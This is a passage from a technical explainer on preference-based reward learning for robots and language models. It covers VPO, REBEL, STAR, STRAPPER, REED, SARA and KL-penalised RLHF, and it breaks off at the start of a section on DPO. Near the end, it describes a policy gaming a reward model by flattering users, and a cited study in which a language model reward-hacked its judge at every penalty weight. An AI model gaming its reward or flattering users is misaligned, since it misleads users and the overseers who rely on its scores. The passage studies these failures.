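$L(r)$ is the cross-entropy loss summed over all comparisons, and $\alpha$ is the regulariser's strength. $J^*(r)$ is the value of the best policy for $r$, after a KL penalty with weight $\beta$ for leaving the reference policy. The sign $s$ is $+1$ when new labels keep arriving (online), so VPO raises $J^*(r)$, and $-1$ when the data are fixed (offline), so VPO lowers it.

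The online half comes from *reward-biased maximum likelihood*, which *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) traces to Kumar and Becker (1982). Plain maximum likelihood picks the reward that best explains the data so far. If a good behaviour did badly in its first few comparisons, the learner drops it and collects no more data about it. A bias towards rewards that allow a higher return keeps such a behaviour as a candidate until enough evidence accumulates against it. Mei and colleagues extended the idea to human comparisons and reversed the sign of the bias for fixed data. Several other groups proposed similar methods at about the same time.

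For fixed data, a second formula gives the same policy and makes the pessimism easier to see:

$$\hat\pi \in \arg\max_\pi \min_r \Big\{ J(r,\pi) + \tfrac{1}{\alpha} L(r) \Big\}$$

$J(r,\pi)$ is the value of policy $\pi$ under $r$, after the same KL penalty. The inner minimum selects the reward that is worst for the policy, but a reward that contradicts the labels increases $L(r)$. The policy therefore has to do well under the least favourable reward that still fits the labels reasonably well. The formula does not estimate how uncertain the reward is.

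REBEL collects labels throughout training, so on this reasoning the plus sign used in 2023 and 2024 suits it better. But the reasoning requires the value of the best policy for each candidate reward, and REBEL's algorithm adds the value of the current policy instead. This raises the reward of behaviour that already appears in the robot's clips, so it does little to show labellers untried behaviour.

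### What VPO guarantees

The online guarantee concerns regret, added up over $T$ rounds. In each round, regret is the highest achievable $J$ minus the $J$ of the policy in use, both calculated with the true reward. Mei and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

$$\text{Regret} \le \tilde{O}\big(e^{2M + M/\beta}\sqrt{\kappa\, d\, T}\big)$$

where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. The proof assumes that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the true reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features. It also assumes that the vector of weights has length at most $M$, for the true reward and every learned one, and that each round solves the optimisation exactly. The factor $\kappa$ compares the reference policy with a fixed calibration policy, which VPO uses to set the level of the reward.

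The bound on the average regret per round falls with $1/\sqrt{T}$, so four times as many rounds halve it. Optimistic methods have the same rate in simpler problems where the learner sees numerical rewards instead of comparisons. However, with $M = 1$, the exponential factor in the bound rises from about 20 at $\beta = 1$ to about 163,000 at $\beta = 0.1$. Chen and colleagues describe a refinement by Li and Yan that avoids this factor in problems with a finite list of behaviours. Its total regret grows with $T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$, which is $T^{2/3}$ at $\beta = 1$, so its average regret per round falls more slowly.

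The offline guarantee also assumes a linear reward with bounded weights. With $N$ comparisons and $\alpha = \sqrt{N}$, the bound on the policy's shortfall shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$ if the comparisons cover the best policy's behaviour well enough. If C is the best behaviour but every comparison is between A and B, more labels don't shrink the bound. Pessimism can keep an overrated behaviour out of the final policy, but it gives the robot no way to learn that an unlabelled behaviour is good.

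VPO sums its loss over comparisons and sets $\alpha = \sqrt{N}$, so the regulariser's weight per comparison is $1/\sqrt{N}$, which is 0.05 with 400 comparisons and 0.005 with 40,000. REBEL's formula averages the likelihood instead and keeps $\lambda$ fixed. In the example with A and B, its predicted preference would stay at 0.85 or 0.95 even after a million labels had confirmed that the correct figure is 0.90. Letting $\lambda$ shrink as labels accumulate, as VPO's weight per comparison does, would remove this bias.

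Mei and colleagues tested both raising and lowering the reward on small artificial problems, averaging 50 runs. In one problem, the learner chose among ten options with random true rewards and received five comparisons per round. With a well-chosen $\alpha$, optimism (raising the reward) ended with less total regret than plain maximum likelihood, although it had slightly more during the first 100 rounds. With fixed data, pessimism (lowering the reward) consistently came closer to the best policy. Mei and colleagues also report better results than established methods when training language models, including on multiple-choice science questions with fixed data.

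None of this evidence involves a robot, and the theorems treat a whole answer as one action. Mei and colleagues extend the formula to sequences of actions, but only where each action fully determines the next state, as adding a word to a text does. A robot's next state also depends on friction, contact and sensor noise. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025) warn in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* that many algorithms with strong guarantees rest on idealised assumptions that may not hold in robotics, and that methods with weaker theoretical support often perform better in practice. VPO is better evidence for the reasoning behind the two signs than for how either would perform on a robot arm.

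### Adding a constant to every reward

Comparisons between segments of equal length don't determine the overall level of the reward, but the regulariser depends on that level. Adding 1 to the reward at every step raises the value by about 100 in a long episode.

With $\lambda = 0.05$, that shift changes the regularised objective by 5. In the example with A and B, the average log-likelihood is −0.33 for the best possible predictions and −0.69 for random guessing. Learning from the labels can therefore improve the objective by at most 0.36 over random guessing, so the easiest way to improve it is to shift all the rewards up or down and ignore the labels. Fixing B's reward at 0 prevented this in the example.

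Mei and colleagues solve the problem by calibration. They consider only rewards whose average under the fixed calibration policy $\pi_{\text{cal}}$ is zero. Chen and colleagues get the same effect by subtracting that average from the value:

$$J^*(r;\pi_{\text{cal}}) = \max_\pi \big\{ \mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{cal}}}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \big\}$$

A constant now appears in both averages and cancels out. What remains is the improvement over the calibration policy.

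The calibration policy also determines what happens to unlabelled behaviour. If each behaviour has its own adjustable reward and $\pi_r$ is the best policy for $r$, then

$$\frac{\partial J^*}{\partial r(C)} = \pi_r(C) - \pi_{\text{cal}}(C)$$

When VPO lowers the value, C's reward settles where this difference is zero, so the robot does C exactly as often as the calibration policy does. Suppose the reference and calibration policies both do A, B and C equally often, $\beta$ is 1, and the weight per comparison is 0.05. The learned rewards are then about 0.88 for A, −1.18 for B and 0.30 for C. The robot still does C a third of the time, so pessimism here doesn't make unlabelled behaviour rarer.

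When VPO raises the value, the same balance is unstable. If C's reward starts midway between those of A and B, which are 2.20 apart, the robot does C about 23% of the time. Because this is less than a third, small training steps lower C's reward further, and the robot does C even less often. A very high reward for C would give a better objective value, but small steps from that starting point lead away from it. The optimistic theorem assumes an exact solution, so it doesn't cover this failure. Chen and colleagues note that a fixed calibration policy can hinder exploration, and Li and Yan's refinement recalibrates to the current policy in every round.

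Deleting one of the two values in the bilevel penalty made calibration necessary, but REBEL's formulas include none. The January 2025 version assumes "without loss of generality" that rewards are never negative. Adding a constant to every reward so that none is negative doesn't change which policy is best when every episode has the same length, but it does change the regularised objective.

In a program built on PEBBLE, the reward for each step stays between −1 and 1, so the reward level can't drift forever and settles near one end of the range. Suppose segments last 50 steps, and the robot nearly always does A and occasionally does C, which still has no labels. A gap of 2.20 between two segments' totals is only 0.044 per step, so fitting the labels uses very little of the range.

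| Reward per step | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding, $\lambda = 0.05$ | 1.00 | 0.956 | 1.00 |
| Subtracting, $\lambda = 0.05$ | −0.97 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

When training adds the value, A and C both reach the upper limit, and B settles at the reward the labels imply relative to A. The predicted preference for A over B is again the correct 90%, so the regulariser no longer exaggerates the gap. When training subtracts the value, B and C reach the lower limit and the predicted preference falls to about 80%. A bounded output therefore prevents infinite rewards, but C's reward still isn't sensible, because C ties with the best or the worst labelled behaviour depending only on whether training adds or subtracts the value.

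The overall level of the reward can change the robot's behaviour if episodes vary in length. When a fall ends the episode, a reward near 1 per step makes it worthwhile to stay upright and do nothing else. If the reward is near −1 per step, falling early reduces the total penalty. Even when episodes have a fixed length, shifting the level by 1 changes the values the critic must predict by about 100, so the critic has to relearn a lot before it can guide the policy again. Subtracting the average learned reward over a fixed set of clips would be a simple way to calibrate REBEL, but the calibrated term needs its own tests because it also lowers the rewards of the behaviour in those clips.

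### Choosing a sign for a physical robot

The case for raising the value is that people keep providing labels and exploration finds improvements. If the reward model undervalues a good way of opening a door, the robot never shows it to anyone, so nobody can correct the mistake. In a simulator, where a failed attempt uses only a little computing time, an optimistic reward model that uses the best policy's value, with some form of calibration, fits both this reasoning and the limited evidence from VPO.

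On hardware, the robot has to carry out an overrated behaviour before anyone can label it. In the test by Mei and colleagues, optimism had slightly higher average regret over the first 100 rounds, which involved 500 comparisons. Each comparison needs two behaviours, so a robot following the same schedule would make 1,000 attempts in those rounds. The worst of those attempts might break the gripper, and it is hard to judge that risk from average regret.

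Whether an untested motion is worth the risk depends on the damage it could cause and on how often the robot will use what it learns. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the motion has a 20% chance of being better than the current one by 1 point per use. Otherwise it causes damage worth $D$ points the first time, and the robot never repeats it. If the robot will do the task 1,000 more times, trying the motion gains 200 points on average and loses $0.8D$, so it is worthwhile when $D$ is below 250. The damage from dropping a plastic cup may well be below that limit, but the damage from a spoon moving fast near a patient's face would be above it.

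The online guarantee is of little use in such cases because it depends on $M$, which limits how large rewards and losses can be. With $\beta = 1$, raising $M$ from 1 to 5 to allow for a severe accident increases the exponential factor from about 20 to over 3 million.

The case for lowering the reward is strongest when real labels are few or slow to arrive. Chi and colleagues list autonomous systems among the areas where collecting data can be high-stakes. The time until the next labels matters more than whether the method counts as online, because even a method that collects labels repeatedly has fixed data between labelling sessions. If the policy trains for thousands of steps on the same reward model in that time, it can exploit an overrated behaviour before anyone sees a clip of it.

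Lowering the value of the *current* policy can also be justified. Training has selected that policy for its high learned reward, so the reward model is especially likely to overestimate its behaviour. VICE, the remedy for exploited success classifiers, does something similar by counting visited states as failures. But VICE also uses examples of genuine success, which keep the reward for doing the task properly from falling too far. REBEL relies on labelled comparisons alone for this, and where there are none, subtracting the current policy's value lowers the reward for good and bad behaviour alike. It may also make an untried behaviour look better by comparison, as it did with C.

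For a real robot arm, lowering the reward of its own behaviour is safer only if this also restrains behaviour the robot has not tried. The pessimistic form of VPO does this by taking the best policy for each candidate reward and tying unlabelled behaviour to a calibration policy, which must itself be safe. Chen and colleagues suggest that optimism and pessimism may have to be combined in settings that are neither purely online nor purely offline. One way would be to explore optimistically in simulation, have people label the results, and fit a pessimistic reward model before any training on hardware. Its success would depend on how well the simulator reproduces the failures that matter.

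A simple experiment could settle the question for REBEL. In April 2024 Chakraborty and colleagues defined $\lambda$ as positive, so they tested only positive values. Running the same code with negative values too would compare the two signs directly. Measuring the average learned reward on a fixed set of clips during those runs would show whether any benefit came with a mere shift in the reward's level.

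## Preventing an overconfident reward model and inflated values

REBEL regularises the reward model based on the robot's current behaviour. Other methods change the labels, the reward network or the critic. Most of them treat the learned reward as overconfident, but one deliberately makes it more confident.

### Why consistent labels never stop the gap from growing

Let $g$ be the gap between the total learned rewards of a preferred and a rejected segment, and $\sigma(g) = 1/(1+e^{-g})$ the predicted preference. If every label on the pair agrees, the Bradley-Terry loss is $\ln(1+e^{-g})$, and its slope is

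$$\frac{dL}{dg} = -(1 - \sigma(g))$$

The slope is negative for every $g$, so training always pushes the two totals further apart. The push weakens from 0.27 at a gap of 1 to 0.007 at a gap of 5 but never reaches zero. Conflicting labels would stop it, as they did in the earlier example where people chose A nine times in ten. But training sets rarely contain the same pair twice, so the labels for nearly every pair look unanimous, even when the teacher would have chosen differently on a second look.

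The usual precautions don't eliminate overconfidence in the reward model. PEBBLE keeps each step's reward between −1 and 1, but the total rewards of two 50-step segments can still differ by 100. Christiano and colleagues allowed for some answers being random, which caps the predicted preference but not the reward gap between segments. The loss therefore still falls whenever the gap grows, only a little more slowly.

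### Label smoothing in STAR

Bai, Zhao and colleagues, in *STAR*, which they presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, make the labels themselves less certain. The preferred segment gets a label of $1-\varepsilon$ instead of 1, and the rejected one gets $\varepsilon$ instead of 0. This is label smoothing, a technique from image classification. For one pair the loss becomes

$$L = -(1-\varepsilon)\ln\sigma(g) - \varepsilon\ln\sigma(-g), \qquad \frac{dL}{dg} = \sigma(g) - (1-\varepsilon)$$

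The slope is zero where $\sigma(g) = 1-\varepsilon$, which gives

$$g = \ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

With STAR's setting of $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the best gap is about 2.94. Beyond that, the loss pulls the two totals back together.

Smoothing sets a target for the reward gap in each labelled pair, which Bai and colleagues call a bounded margin, but it does not cap the reward itself. Suppose a teacher prefers a good clip to a mediocre one, and the mediocre one to a bad one. Smoothing sets both gaps to 2.94, which puts the good and bad clips 5.89 apart. If the teacher also compares the good and bad clips, no set of rewards can give all three pairs a gap of 2.94. Training then results in a compromise, with gaps of 2.31 between neighbouring clips and 4.62 between the good and bad clips.

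Smoothing also has no direct effect on behaviour that nobody labelled, such as the spoon moving behind the patient's head. As in the driving example, shrinking every reward by the same factor doesn't help, although the scale does matter if training also includes a fixed-weight KL penalty or bonus for varied actions. To help, smoothing has to improve the proportions between rewards. It may do so by weakening the training pressure to use incidental details of single clips to separate pairs that the model already ranks correctly.

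### Label smoothing and the robot's own value

Since $\ln\sigma(-g) = \ln\sigma(g) - g$, the smoothed loss simplifies to

$$L = \ln(1+e^{-g}) + \varepsilon g$$

Smoothing is therefore the ordinary loss plus a penalty of $\varepsilon$ per unit of reward gap. Equation 9 of the January 2025 version of REBEL, by Chakraborty and colleagues, instead adds a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of the robot's value. If there are two one-step behaviours with consistent labels, the rejected one's reward is fixed at 0, and the robot always does the preferred one, then the robot's value equals the gap. With $\lambda = \varepsilon$, the two objectives are then identical, and both are minimised at a gap of $\ln((1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon)$.

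They separate as soon as one of these conditions changes. Here both weights are 0.05:

| Change to the example | Label smoothing | Subtracting the robot's value |
|---|---|---|
| The robot does the rejected behaviour, and the preferred one's reward is fixed | Predicted preference still 0.95 | Gap grows until a limit on the rewards stops it |
| The labels split evenly | Predicted preference 0.50 | 0.45 for the behaviour the robot does |
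| Every reward rises by a constant | No effect | The objective changes |
| The robot does something nobody has labelled | No direct effect | Its reward falls |

Smoothing is the more reliable remedy for overconfidence because it always penalises the gap in predicted reward. However, it doesn't respond to changes in the policy, as agent preference was meant to do.

### A critic that uses only stored actions

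The critic can overestimate returns even when the reward model is accurate, because it learns partly from its own predictions. For each stored step, the critic's target is the reward plus the discounted value it predicts for the policy's next action. If the robot has never tried that action, the prediction is a guess, and the policy favours actions with high predicted values. The overestimates then spread back to earlier states.

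STAR trains a second, conservative critic that looks only at actions in the replay buffer. For problems with a finite list of states and actions, the update is

$$\hat Q(s,a) \leftarrow \sum_{s'} \hat p(s' \mid s,a)\Big[\hat r(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a' \text{ tried in } s'} \hat Q(s',a')\Big]$$

where $\hat p$ is how often the stored action led to each next state. Suppose an arm next to a drawer has tried pulling gently, worth 5, and pulling sideways, worth 3. It has never yanked the handle, but the ordinary critic guesses that yanking is worth 9. With a reward of 1 for the step before and a discount factor of 0.99, the ordinary target is 9.91 and the conservative one is 5.95.

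Bai and colleagues prove that this estimate never exceeds the optimal value, because the best of the tried actions can't be better than the best of all actions. The two values are equal once the buffer covers every action in every state. But both use the *learned* reward, so if the reward model overrates something the robot has done even once, the conservative critic overrates it too. For example, if the spoon went behind the head in 1% of attempts, that movement would be in the buffer, and the critic would repeat any overrating of it.

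Robot actions are continuous, so the buffer rarely holds two actions from exactly the same state. STAR replaces the maximum with a softened average, which approaches the mean of the stored values when the temperature $\beta$ is large and their maximum when $\beta$ is small. The formula that behaves this way is $\beta \ln \mathbb{E}[e^{Q/\beta}]$, but the paper prints $\beta \ln \mathbb{E}[\tfrac{1}{\beta}e^{Q}]$, which does not. With the corrected formula and STAR's $\beta$ of 6, equally common values of 5 and 3 give 4.08, close to their plain average of 4.

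The conservative critic then defines a reference policy, $\hat\pi(a \mid s) \propto e^{\hat Q(s,a)}$. In the drawer example, this policy would pull gently 88% of the time and sideways 12%. With a finite list of actions, it chooses only among those the robot has tried. The proof doesn't cover the continuous version, which spreads probability over all actions, including ones for which the conservative critic has no data.

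### The sign of the penalty

STAR penalises the robot's policy for leaving this reference. The text says that the penalty draws the policy towards $\hat\pi$, but the printed objective, which training maximises, is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s,\pi(s)) + \eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \hat\pi)\big]$$

The term needs a minus sign here, because a plus sign rewards the policy for moving away. An earlier version of the method has the same mismatch. In *Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning via Aligned Experience Estimation*, Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2024) state that they minimise the divergence, but they add it to an objective that they maximise. Both papers also give a loss for discrete actions, where the plus sign is correct because training minimises the loss. The sign probably carried over from one formula to the other.

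STAR's algorithm listings also mistakenly cite the unsmoothed reward loss and the policy objective without the penalty, so anyone who followed them literally would train without either regulariser. The ablations suggest that the code used both, but readers would have to check the code to confirm the penalty's sign.

Written out with the minus sign, the objective is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[Q + \eta\,\hat Q\big] + \eta \cdot \text{entropy of } \pi - \text{constant}$$

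The penalty therefore adds a share $\eta$ of the conservative value to the ordinary one, plus a bonus for varied actions. STAR sets $\eta$ to 0.1. In the drawer example, pulling gently scores $5 + 0.5$ and yanking scores $9 + 0.1\hat Q$, so the conservative critic's value for yanking would have to be below −35 to outweigh the ordinary critic's guess. A penalty this small mostly affects choices between actions that the ordinary critic values almost equally.

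### How well STAR works

Bai and colleagues tested STAR on 18 simulated tasks with five runs each. In the six online tasks, a scripted teacher used the true reward to label every pair correctly. The budgets were small, at 100 comparisons for Cheetah Run, Button Press and Window Open, 200 for Walker, 1,000 for Quadruped and 4,000 for Sweep Into. The scores below are fractions of SAC's score with the true reward. MRN (Meta-Reward-Net, 2022), from an overlapping team, also uses bilevel optimisation, and updates the reward model partly based on the policy's performance.

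| Method | Control Suite | Meta-World | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAR | 0.881 | 1.000 | 0.941 |
| MRN | 0.781 | 0.614 | 0.698 |
| PEBBLE | 0.704 | 0.358 | 0.531 |
| SURF | 0.550 | 0.309 | 0.430 |

The ablations take the method apart. Cheetah Run shows the true return, the other tasks the success rate.

| Task | Neither part | Smoothing only | Policy penalty only | Both (STAR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
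| Sweep Into | 41.6% | 51.4% | 59.7% | 81.2% |
| Window Open | 10.0% | 41.2% | 50.0% | 65.0% |
| Cheetah Run | 491.5 | 579.7 | 609.2 | 713.5 |

The policy penalty alone did better than smoothing alone on all three tasks. On Window Open, the penalty alone gained 40 points and smoothing alone gained 31.2, but using both gained only 55. On Sweep Into, using both gained more than the sum of their separate effects. The table doesn't give the spread between runs, so these interactions are uncertain. Smoothing helped noticeably even at $\varepsilon = 0.01$, but very large values biased the reward. Tasks with fewer labels did best with more smoothing, as one would expect if smoothing makes up for missing evidence.

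The offline experiments used real human preferences, between 100 and 1,000 pairs per task, on stored robot experience from two benchmark collections, D4RL and Robosuite. The abstract's claimed gain of 29.7% over the best existing methods matches STAR's average advantage over one rival, Inverse Preference Learning (IPL), across the three groups of tasks. The advantage over DTR, the rival with the highest average, is only about 4%. Another team left one of the groups, the maze task AntMaze, out of its experiments because of a reported bug. Without AntMaze, the gain over IPL shrinks to about 6%, and on the Robosuite tasks IPL did slightly better than STAR.

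### Why rankings of these methods change

SURF is PEBBLE with two additions, yet it scores lower than PEBBLE in STAR's experiments. In REBEL's it scored higher. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, compared the same methods over ten runs, and the order changed even within their paper:

| Comparison | PEBBLE | SURF | MRN |
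|---|---|---|---|
| STAR's online average | 0.531 | 0.430 | 0.698 |
| Metcalf and colleagues, perfect teacher | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Metcalf and colleagues, perfect and flawed teachers | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

The number of labels explains part of this. On Cheetah Run, Metcalf and colleagues found that SURF scored 0.55 to PEBBLE's 0.35 with 50 labels, but 0.56 to PEBBLE's 0.86 with 500. The number of labels can't explain everything, because SURF also beat PEBBLE on Walker and Quadruped with 50 labels, while in STAR's experiments it averaged lower than PEBBLE across the same three tasks. The two teams also calculated scores differently. Metcalf and colleagues averaged the ratio to SAC over the whole of training, which favours methods that learn early.

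A published ranking depends on one team's settings and label budget as much as on the methods. A difference of 0.1 between two methods can easily reverse in the next paper. STAR leads MRN by that much on walking and running, and by nearly four times as much on manipulation. The ablations are better evidence than either lead because they vary one part at a time in the same code.

### Ensembles: disagreement as a warning or an invitation

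An ensemble is a set of reward models that start from different random weights and train on the same labels. Their predictions tend to be similar for behaviour like that in the labelled clips and to differ elsewhere, so the spread of predictions gives a rough measure of uncertainty. An uncertainty penalty subtracts this spread from the average reward. Suppose three models give an untried motion 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and all give a familiar one 0.4. The untried motion has the higher average, 0.5. Subtracting one standard deviation lowers its score to 0.17 but leaves the familiar motion at 0.4, so the robot stays with the familiar one.

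PEBBLE, STAR and the methods that Metcalf and colleagues tested all train three reward models, but use disagreement between them mainly to choose which pairs the teacher should label. RUNE, a 2022 extension of PEBBLE, guides exploration towards behaviour on which the models disagree, whereas a penalty would discourage that behaviour. In the tests by Metcalf and colleagues, RUNE nearly doubled PEBBLE's score on Quadruped with 500 labels, from 0.56 to 1.10, but its average with a perfect teacher was no better than PEBBLE's. None of these experiments tests a penalty on a robot. A penalty would also miss errors that all the models share. If every labelled clip shows the spoon approaching from the front, all three models may well reward a smaller signed distance.

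### STRAPPER: more confidence instead of less

*STRAPPER* (Kang, He and colleagues, 2023) addresses the opposite fault, an underconfident reward model. Like SURF, the method trains on pseudo-labels. It also trains the reward model to give the same answer when the program slightly alters a clip, for instance by scaling the state by up to half a per cent. This consistency regularisation has a weakness in preference learning that the paper calls the *similarity trap*. A car that drives straight is better than one that swerves, unless the first car fails to avoid a pedestrian. Two nearly identical clips can therefore deserve opposite labels, and a model trained to treat them alike becomes unsure about both.

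Their remedy, peer regularisation, takes the model's prediction for one pair, measures its loss against the label of another pair drawn at random, and subtracts that loss. The random label carries no information, so the model loses credit for predictions that would fit any label. If the two possible labels are equally common in the data, the total loss for a consistently labelled pair works out as

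$$-\ln\sigma(g) + \tfrac12\ln\sigma(g) + \tfrac12\ln\sigma(-g) = -\frac{g}{2}$$

The ordinary loss pushes the gap $g$ wider, but this push fades as the model becomes certain, and label smoothing eventually reverses it. Peer regularisation keeps the push at one half however large the gap grows. Even if the teacher prefers the segment only nine times in ten, the loss is $-0.4g$, which still has no minimum. The model learns the majority preference, which may be why the method copes well with occasional wrong labels.

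In three runs per task with a scripted teacher, STRAPPER matched or beat PEBBLE and SURF on manipulation, but peer regularisation made walking worse. Kang and colleagues explain that small differences rarely cause failure in walking, and that the extra confidence reduces exploration. Yet in a separate test on Walker, STRAPPER was more robust than its rivals to noisier labels.

Smoothing and peer regularisation push confidence in opposite directions, yet each improved results on Window Open. Differences in setup partly explain this, since STRAPPER's consistency term had already lowered the model's confidence and STAR had far fewer labels. Still, these results make it hard to argue that overconfidence is always what limits these methods.

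### Rewards that know what actions lead to

Metcalf and colleagues start from the idea that people judge outcomes, whereas an ordinary reward model scores each state and action without information about what follows. Their method, REED, first trains part of the reward network to predict a compressed description of the next state. This training needs no labels, so it can use every step the robot has taken. A single linear layer, trained on the labelled pairs, then maps the same internal features to a reward. Actions with similar consequences get similar features, and so similar rewards.

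On Walker with 50 labels, the contrastive version of REED, which learns to pick the true next state out of several candidates, raised PEBBLE's score from 0.21 to 0.62. Its average over all tasks with a perfect teacher was 0.64, against PEBBLE's 0.46. A control experiment replaced next-state prediction with a task based on altered images. This barely changed the score on Walker with 50 labels (5.6% against 5.5%), so the benefit seems to come from learning the consequences of actions and not just from having a second training task.

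REED does not always outperform other methods. On Quadruped with 50 labels, the contrastive version scored 0.31, compared with 0.38 for PEBBLE and 0.83 for MRN. A second version, trained only to match the representation of the next state, often collapsed on manipulation tasks, where successive states look so alike that the network could succeed by giving them all the same representation. REED updates its features as the policy visits new states, but its information about preferences still comes from the labelled clips.

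### SARA: reward as resemblance

*Similarity as Reward Alignment* (Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz, 2025) drops the Bradley-Terry model. Its method, SARA, splits the labelled pairs into a set of preferred clips and a set of rejected clips, and discards the pairings. A network learns to compress each set into a list of numbers, so that two random halves of the preferred set get similar lists and the preferred and rejected sets get different ones. The reward for new behaviour is its cosine similarity to the preferred set. This lies between −1 and 1, so training cannot widen the gap between preferred and rejected rewards without limit. A few wrongly labelled clips also have little influence on what the set has in common.

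The drawback is that the reward measures how closely a clip resembles the preferred clips, not how good it is. A clip better than any of them may score lower because it is unusual, and a mediocre clip that won one comparison and lost another belongs to both the preferred and the rejected set.

Rajaram and colleagues took human labels for stored robot data and flipped some of them at random. These are returns on one dataset for Hopper, averaged over eight runs, next to those of Preference Transformer, a Bradley-Terry method:

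| Labels flipped | SARA | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.7 | 74.5 |
| 10% | 83.7 | 86.3 |
| 20% | 82.9 | 49.8 |
| 40% | 65.8 | 58.7 |

Across six datasets and four error rates, SARA beat Preference Transformer in 16 of 24 comparisons. Rajaram and colleagues report this as statistically significant ($p = 0.0065$), but the 24 results are not independent because each dataset appears four times. They also point out that Bradley-Terry methods can still do better with clean labels from mostly expert behaviour. SARA has so far worked only with a fixed set of labels, not with labels that arrive during training.

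### Which methods were tested for overoptimisation

None of these papers plots both the learned and the true return of a policy during training. They mostly measure how much true return, or how many successes, a method gets from a given set of labels.

| Method | Main test | Nearest evidence about overoptimisation |
|---|---|---|
| STAR | Few labels | Critic's predictions against true returns on one task |
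| STRAPPER | Few labels, wrong labels | None |
| REED | Few labels, wrong labels | None in the main comparisons |
| SARA | Wrong labels | Correlation of learned and true rewards on stored data |

STAR's test comes closest. On Cheetah Run, Bai and colleagues compared the critic's average prediction over 10,000 states with the discounted true reward that the policy went on to collect. SURF's predictions were 32% too high, MRN's 25% and STAR's 7%. But the critic predicts learned reward, so the gap combines the critic's overestimation with any tendency of the reward model to rate behaviour too highly. The gap also depends on the scale of the learned reward, which preference comparisons only partly determine and which smoothing tends to shrink. Comparing the critic's predictions with the learned return as well would separate the two errors. Bai and colleagues also scored behaviour from a STAR-trained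 policy on two tasks, and the learned reward followed the true reward more closely over time with smoothing than without. That is the right behaviour to check, but the result doesn't show what happens under further training.

SARA's correlations come from the stored data, before a new policy could exploit the reward. They also predict the trained policy's performance poorly. On a Hopper dataset with many expert attempts and unaltered labels, SARA's reward had a correlation of 0.55 with the true reward, and Preference Transformer's had −0.09. Yet the policy trained on Preference Transformer's reward earned a higher true return, 89.6 against 80.5.

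## How language models are kept close to a reference policy

Chakraborty and colleagues put REBEL's regulariser in the reward model because they saw no stable pretrained policy that a robot could be held to. Language models do have one, because they learn from a huge body of text and then from examples of good answers before they are trained on comparisons. By then they already answer many questions sensibly. Developers use the model from this stage as the reference policy, and Lambert describes the KL penalty for leaving it as the most popular regulariser in RLHF as of 2026.

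### The objective and its solution

Write $x$ for a prompt and $y$ for an answer. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the standard objective as

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

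The KL divergence is zero when the two policies are identical. It is an average over the trained policy's answers, so it is large when that policy often gives answers that the reference rarely gives. The training program estimates it by comparing the probabilities that the two policies assign to each word or word fragment in the answers the model writes during training.

The best policy has a simple formula:

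$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta}$$

$Z(x)$ rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. $\pi^*$ is the solution because the objective can be rewritten as $\beta \ln Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. Only the second term depends on the policy, and the KL divergence is smallest when $\pi = \pi^*$. This is the same reweighting as in the feeding robot example, with $\eta = 1/\beta$.

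Suppose a language model can give an adequate, good or nonsense answer to a question. The reward model correctly scores the adequate answer 1 and the good answer 2, but it scores the nonsense answer 6 when the true reward is 0.

| | Reference | $\beta = 3$ | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequate answer | 60% | 50% | 19% | 0.3% |
| Good answer | 39% | 45% | 34% | 1.3% |
| Nonsense answer | 1% | 4% | 47% | 98% |
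| True return | 1.38 | 1.41 | 0.87 | 0.03 |

With $\beta = 3$, the penalty keeps the nonsense answer to about 4%, but the good answer gains only six percentage points. If the reward model had scored the nonsense correctly, $\beta = 1$ would have raised the good answer to 64% and the true return to 1.64. With the scoring error, the penalty limits the damage, but no value of $\beta$ raises the true return above about 1.41.

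### What the penalty assumes

The formula multiplies the reference's own probabilities, so the reference has to be competent. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), a study of image models, shows this for rewards of 0 or 1. At the optimum, the model still can't produce anything the reference never produces, so if the reference never succeeds, the success rate stays at zero for any value of $\beta$. Otherwise, training multiplies the odds of a correct output by $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$, a success rate of 10% rises to 23%.

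The penalty also relies on the reward model being least accurate about outputs that are rare under the reference. This is plausible when the reward model was trained on human comparisons of the reference's own answers. Rafailov and colleagues give this inaccuracy as a reason for the penalty, along with keeping the answers varied. But the penalty depends only on how rare an answer is, so even if the third answer deserved its reward of 6, $\beta = 3$ would still hold its probability to 4%.

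A policy can exploit the reward model's errors about common answers while staying close to the reference policy. Suppose the reference flatters the user in 30% of its answers and the reward model overrates flattery. A policy that flatters every time has a KL divergence from the reference of only $\ln(1/0.3) \approx 1.2$, compared with 4.6 if the reference flattered in 1% of its answers.

A stronger KL penalty doesn't always help. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on scores from another language model, the judge, and tried penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1. The trained model showed similar reward hacking at every weight when scored by a stronger judge used only for evaluation. Gao and colleagues had also found that adding a KL penalty didn't measurably improve the true score.

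### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) builds the penalty into training on the comparisons, without a separate reward model or any reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues start from the formula for the best policy and solve it for the reward:

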